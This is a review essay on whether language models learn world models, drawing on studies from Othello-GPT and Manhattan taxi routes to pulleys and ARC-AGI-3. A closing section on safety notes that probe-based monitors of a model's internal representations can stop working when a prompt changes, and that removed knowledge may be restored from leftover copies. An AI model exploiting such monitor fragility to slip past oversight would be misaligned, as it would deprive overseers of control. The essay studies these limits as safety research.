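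Whether such a bag of heuristics is a world model depends on which part of the definition one applies. One part requires the model to preserve structure, so the network's record of the board has to change with each move as the board does. The update can use one rule or a thousand, as long as the result is right. Othello-GPT comes close to meeting this condition for the boards it was trained on, since the probes recover 99.5% of squares.

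Efficiency is harder to judge, because it can mean that an algorithm is short to write down or that it is quick to run. The shortest program for Othello starts with the opening position and updates it move by move, so 40 moves take 40 sequential updates. Othello-GPT cannot do this because it has only eight layers. A large set of local rules working in parallel takes longer to describe but needs fewer steps. One commenter on the students' post thought it plausible that the network was close to the best that its architecture allows. The set of rules may well be efficient for a network with limited steps, though Mitchell is right that it would work poorly in new situations. She points out that it could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

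Mitchell compares the bag of heuristics to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. She suggests that people form abstract models because their memory and processing speed are limited, whereas a large network has room for a huge number of special rules. This complicates Yildirim and Paul's idea of a resource-rational tradeoff, since such a network may not have to compress its rules into a compact model. Mitchell concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that LLMs have abstract world models, but she does not claim that they have none. She thinks people probably use a mixture of models and heuristics too.

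The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further, arguing in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025) that LLMs never form proper world models of anything. He cites illegal chess moves by ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since superseded. He calls Othello the only solid result on the other side. He also expects a world model to be explicit and stable, like a database, which Yildirim and Paul's definition does not require.

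Other evidence suggests that networks can learn more than heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the chess program Leela internally represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. But Leela receives the board directly, so this doesn't show what a network can learn from a list of moves.

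### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network with a faulty model can still pass the test of predicting legal moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

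Their main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi journeys into a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and another from random routes. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. Linear probes could identify the current intersection from the networks' activity at least 91% of the time. For new journeys, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

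The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The first checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether, when two routes lead to different situations, the network recognises continuations that are possible in one and not the other. They also replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal turns, as a detour would, and checked whether it still found a valid route. They ran the same tests on two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on about 110,000 tournament games. In this table, a perfect score is 1.

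| Training data | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations told apart | Valid routes or games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

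The researchers also drew a map from the routes that the third Manhattan network produced. The map included streets with impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional errors by a network with an accurate map would therefore not explain the result.

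The first test is strict, though, because the network fails for a pair of routes if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that it allows after one route but gives less than a 1% probability after the other. With a threshold of one in a million instead of 1%, the network trained on random routes scored 0.99 on this test, but only 0.11 at telling different situations apart. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean the network had learned half the map. When the researchers forced detours by replacing half its turns at random, it still found valid routes 97% of the time.

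The Othello-GPT from the famous experiments passes all these tests, which strengthens the case that it has a usable model of the board. But the network trained on tournament games fails them, which gives more weight to Yildirim and Paul's caveat about dense sampling. Random play reveals more of the rules because it leads to strange positions that good players avoid.

The random data sets were also larger, which might explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. The Manhattan network trained with simulated traffic was much larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had about ten times as many routes to learn from, yet it did hardly any better. People write with purposes in mind, so ordinary text may resemble tournament games more than random ones.

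### Planets and forces

In 2025 some of the same researchers asked whether a network could get from the paths of planets to the law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law says that force is proportional to

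m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers fitted a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of these was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether.

They also trained several kinds of network on Othello, then gave them new tasks that depended on the board. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it reported still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. This is compatible with Nanda's result, because a network may contain information about every square and still fail to use it when learning something else.

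Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to the way the earlier team had presented the data. That team cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring intervals were close together. The network only partly learned which intervals were close, so it had a poor basis for calculating distances. This is a simple case of Yildirim and Paul's worry about tokens. Even when every part of a world can have a token, the tokens may not show how the parts are related.

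Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the task. They gave the network ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how much of the past it could use. With a hundred earlier positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, the reverse was true, and the R² for force reached about 0.999. Two positions are too few to fix an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt,

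next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

and the acceleration depends on the force.

The researchers call these a Keplerian and a Newtonian world model, after Kepler, who described the orbits, and Newton, who explained them. Their evidence comes from probes, so it shows that the network encodes the force but not that it uses the force to make predictions. The network with the longer history also made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse, even though an ellipse cannot be used to predict what would happen if the sun became heavier.

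## Tests on models trained on ordinary language

Othello-GPT was not trained on English text, so Yildirim and Paul also looked for signs of world models in networks trained on ordinary text. The best evidence they found in 2023 was a weak correlation, roughly 0.2, between how language models represent colour words and how people perceive the colours.

### Colour words

The figure comes from Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, who tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models that predate ChatGPT. They placed 18 common English colour terms in a standard colour space, where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. Then they checked whether the models' internal activity for the words showed the same pattern of similarities. For example, if red is closer to orange than to blue in the colour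 space, it should also be closer to orange in the model. Their measure, Kendall's τ, counts how often the two agree on such comparisons:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (all comparisons).

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.2 means that they agree 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better. But they thought a weak match even for colour was a bad sign for harder subjects such as physics, because colour space has only three dimensions and people write about colours a great deal.

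They didn't mention the study's other measure, which gave a much stronger result. Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear mapping, much like a linear probe, to predict a colour's position from a model's activity. It scored about 0.75 out of 1, after they subtracted the same method's score on shuffled colours. The activity therefore contains the arrangement of the colours, presumably mixed with other information about the words that blurs the raw similarities. However, a simple table of which words tend to occur near each colour term scored 0.70 to 0.72. Text clearly carries information about how colours look, as Yildirim and Paul's idea about compression requires, but a network can pick up most of it just by counting which words occur near each other.

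*From Tokens to States* (2026) cites a finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that Llama 2, a model from 2023, has linear representations of geographic space and calendar time. Finding such a representation doesn't show that the model uses it.

Yildirim and Paul asked for benchmarks that draw on cognitive science, in areas such as intuitive physics and mental maps, to measure *how much* worldly knowledge an LLM has.

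### Finding the way

Yildirim helped to create one such test, published in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers described a walk in words, naming an object at each stop. Suppose you start at an apple, go up to a banana, right to an orange and down to a grape. If you then go left, you are back at the apple. You haven't been told this, but anyone who pictures the route can see it. The researchers picked the objects at random, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

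The test used a three-by-three square grid, a ring of 12 points, a grid of triangles and a grid of hexagons, with eight moves in each. It compared the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with 18 people. Guessing among the objects on the route would be right one time in eight, an accuracy of about 0.13.

| Share of correct answers | Square | Ring | Triangle | Hexagon | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
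| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the prompt required it to answer without any explanation, while the people had half an hour for 14 questions.

GPT-4's mistakes are more informative than its scores. In one version, the researchers first listed a square grid row by row, so that an object directly below another came three places later in the text. GPT-4's wrong answers were unusually often three or six places from the right one, which is one or two rows up or down. If it had stored the grid as a plain list, it should have confused objects that were next to each other in the list, so the errors suggest that it represented the grid in two dimensions. It also did nearly as well when the researchers turned the square grid by 45 degrees (0.66, against 0.71 for the upright grid in that comparison). Its ability therefore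 did not depend on one particular wording, as its answer about the ball and the box seemed to.

The mistakes on the other grids showed no such pattern. On hexagons, GPT-4 often just named the first object on the route. So it seems to have had a usable map of square grids and little or no map of hexagonal ones, which fits Yildirim and Paul's idea of partial worldly knowledge. Yamada and colleagues suggest that tables, city blocks and maze-solving programs make square grids common in training text. People also did worst on hexagons.

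*Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024) also found that LLMs reasoning in text did well on square grids but worse on other shapes. Their results on the other shapes improved greatly when they could draw the route. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) introduced a different set of grid problems in *Grid Spatial Understanding*. The newest models could solve these by March 2026, though the two researchers thought the models might still fail on harder versions.

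### Having a map and using it

An LLM can also form a map and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave models a list of the words visited on a long random walk across it. In the open-weight models Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, the internal activity for words on neighbouring squares grew more alike as the walk went on, until it mirrored the grid.

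The researchers then paired words from the grid to illustrate a rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The models were right about 40% of the time at best. Some exceeded 75% on the smaller grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The researchers call a representation "inert" if a model has it but can't use it.

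GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering, had some success when the hidden layout was a line, but their accuracy collapsed when it was a grid.

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues published a partial solution in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They put complete worked examples before the question, each with its own walk, rule and answer, and with the words in different places. This improved the results of nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models they examined most closely, a probe could read the grid equally well with or without the examples. But the examples increased the harm to performance from removing the part of the activity that encoded the grid, relative to removing a random part of the same size, so the examples had led the models to use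 a map they already had.

This is the same sort of evidence that made Othello-GPT convincing, but it comes from models trained on ordinary language. The grid is still an artificial world that the models learned from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that they acquired a model of falling objects or pouring liquids from their training text.

### Only what the goal needs

Yildirim and Paul predicted that an LLM would keep only as much of a world model as is useful for its tasks. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) tested a similar prediction in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, using a small world of containers in a row. A prompt lists what each container holds and what it should hold, and the model has to move along the row, picking up and putting down objects.

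Such a model could keep track of the world in more or less detail. A full description gives the location of every object and so allows the model to predict the effect of any action. A coarser one keeps only how useful each action is for reaching the goal. It can treat two situations s₁ and s₂ as the same if

Q\*(s₁,a) = Q\*(s₂,a) for every action a,

where Q\* is the most reward the model can still expect after taking that action. If a distant basket already holds what it should, it makes no difference whether that is a coat or a crown. The coarsest useful description keeps only the best next action.

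Given only worked examples, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral 7B reached the goal 3% and 2% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 88% and 92%. Probes on the fine-tuned models could recover which object to move next, in which direction, and much about the longer-term value of actions, but little about where all the objects were. The largest Phi-3 model showed a weaker form of this pattern without fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't only a product of training on the task.

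This supports the prediction of a resource-rational tradeoff, but the researchers took these readings at the point where a model chooses its next action. When they probed a fine-tuned Llama 2 at the earlier words that named the objects, they could recover almost all the locations. An LLM can draw on its activity at earlier words, so the models may have saved resources by not copying every location forward, rather than by discarding the locations.

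The study also suggests that Othello-GPT may keep only what it needs to predict legal moves. In Othello, the list of legal moves reveals most of the board, so even a network that did this would have to keep most of the board. Finding the board inside Othello-GPT therefore doesn't show that it would record a whole world if its task required less.

### Pulleys and impossible events

Physical reasoning is closer to what Yildirim and Paul meant by worldly knowledge. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested it with pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines. A system's mechanical advantage is how far you pull the rope divided by how far the weight rises. With an advantage of 2, you need half the force but pull twice the distance. Adding a pulley often increases the advantage, but not if the pulley only redirects the rope.

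The researchers gave models the computer code for drawing each pulley system instead of the picture. They tested GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 with vision and Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, and GPT-4o in May 2025. When asked for the mechanical advantage, from 1 to 5, the models were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates depended mostly on the number of pulleys. In a second test, the models chose between a working system and one with the same parts scattered at random, and were right 81% of the time.

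In the third, harder test, both systems looked properly connected, but pulling the rope in one of them transferred no force to the weight. In May 2025 GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 51%, no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 55%, but getting a pair right did not make it more likely to get the same pair right when the two systems swapped sides, so the researchers attributed this small advantage to chance.

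The three tests come close to a good test of partial world models, because they use the same unusual material and vary how closely a model has to follow the mechanism. Success on the scattered parts and failure on the disconnected force suggest either a very coarse model of pulleys or a few rules of thumb, such as counting the pulleys. But a model that misread the coordinates in the code could fail the third test even if it understood pulleys. A version that stated in words which rope passes over which pulley would help to distinguish misreading the code from misunderstanding pulleys.

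Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness with a broader benchmark, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*. They tested 20 openly available models from 2024 or earlier on 4,374 items, such as whether a piano in front of Ali is to his left or right after he turns left. All the models did worse than people, scoring highest on social interactions and properties and lowest on physical and spatial relations.

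All these scores depend on a model's answers, which may not reflect what it has learned. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Brown University, looked inside models to see whether they distinguish possible from impossible events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical. Many of the sentences it used came from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which found that people reliably separate impossible events from nonsensical ones even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

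The Brown researchers took pairs of sentences from two categories and recorded a model's activity at the end of each. They subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ is the activity for, say, a probable event and r₋ the activity for an impossible one. For a new pair, the sentence whose activity lies further in the direction v should be the probable one. The researchers tested versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. In those with at least two billion parameters, this method separated the categories as well as or better than the probability the model gave to each sentence.

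The directions also reflected disagreement among people. The table shows the share of people who called an event possible and two predictions of that share from Gemma 2 (nine billion parameters).

| Event | People | From internal directions | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
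| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

A model's choice of words is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned about possibility, since the probability of a sentence also depends on factors such as how common its words are. But a network could learn which events people treat as impossible, such as cleaning a cloud, without modelling clouds or working out why nobody can clean one. The researchers suggest testing the directions on sentences that break different laws of physics in controlled ways, which would show more about the physical principles a model has picked up.

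### What a perfect score supports

Most of the models in these studies are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to find out how each one works by acting in it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

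In Yildirim and Paul's terms, this is strong evidence of unusually flexible instrumental knowledge. Memorised text is unlikely to explain success in environments the model has to explore. The result also bears on Goddu and colleagues' claim that prediction alone can't give a system a grasp of what it is to make something happen. A system that does well on ARC-AGI-3 has learned what its own actions bring about, at least in these games. Goddu and colleagues could reply that developers also train current models by rewarding successful actions, so such a system no longer learns only by predicting text.

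The score is weaker evidence of worldly knowledge, because that knowledge concerns real things and these environments are invented. Succeeding in them suggests that the system can build a model of a new world, but not that it has a good model of this one. The score also does not show whether the system builds a compact model or combines many narrow tactics. The taxi networks that Vafa and colleagues studied found correct routes with a faulty map, and the fault became apparent only when the researchers added detours. The gap between 70.3% and 100% shows that the result depends on the setup as well as the model.

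High scores also remove a useful source of evidence, the model's mistakes, from which Yamada and colleagues inferred GPT-4's two-dimensional map. Without mistakes to analyse, researchers need harder problems or access to the model's internal activity, but OpenAI does not publish the weights of its leading models.

### A place to set constraints

Yildirim and Paul argued that LLMs are hard to make safe because they have no readable, high-level interface for programming their behaviour, and that an explicit world model would provide one. For example, if a household robot's program has a variable for the bath water's temperature, an engineer can read it and forbid the robot to put a child in the bath when the temperature is above a set value. Yildirim and Paul proposed combining LLMs with separate world models, or designing networks that people can program directly.

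The argument works for explicit world models, but researchers can't automatically read or change one hidden in a network's weights. They could do so with Othello-GPT's representation of the board because they knew the rules, had the correct position for every training example and knew which 64 squares to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of everything an LLM might represent.

Even a known representation can be hard to track. When Matsutani and colleagues added worked examples to a prompt, the models' record of the grid moved to different directions in their internal activity, and probes trained on prompts with the examples failed to read it from prompts without them. A safety monitor that relied on such a probe might stop working when a user changed the prompt. The researchers also had to remove the grid many times, because one pass could leave copies from which the network might restore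 it. Someone trying to block dangerous knowledge would face the same problem.

Some recent AI agents do keep an explicit record outside the network. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that turn an agent's observations into named variables. When the task is to find and move household objects, the variables include the agent's location, the places it has searched and what it is carrying. Hiding groups of variables lowered the agent's success rate by up to 36.1 percentage points, which shows that it relies on them. An engineer could use such a record to stop an agent from carrying a knife into a child's bedroom.

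That constraint would still fail if the program recorded the knife as a spoon, or if the agent could act without checking the record. It also covers only what the variables describe, so a rule against frightening the child would need a variable for fear and a reliable way to tell when the child is afraid.
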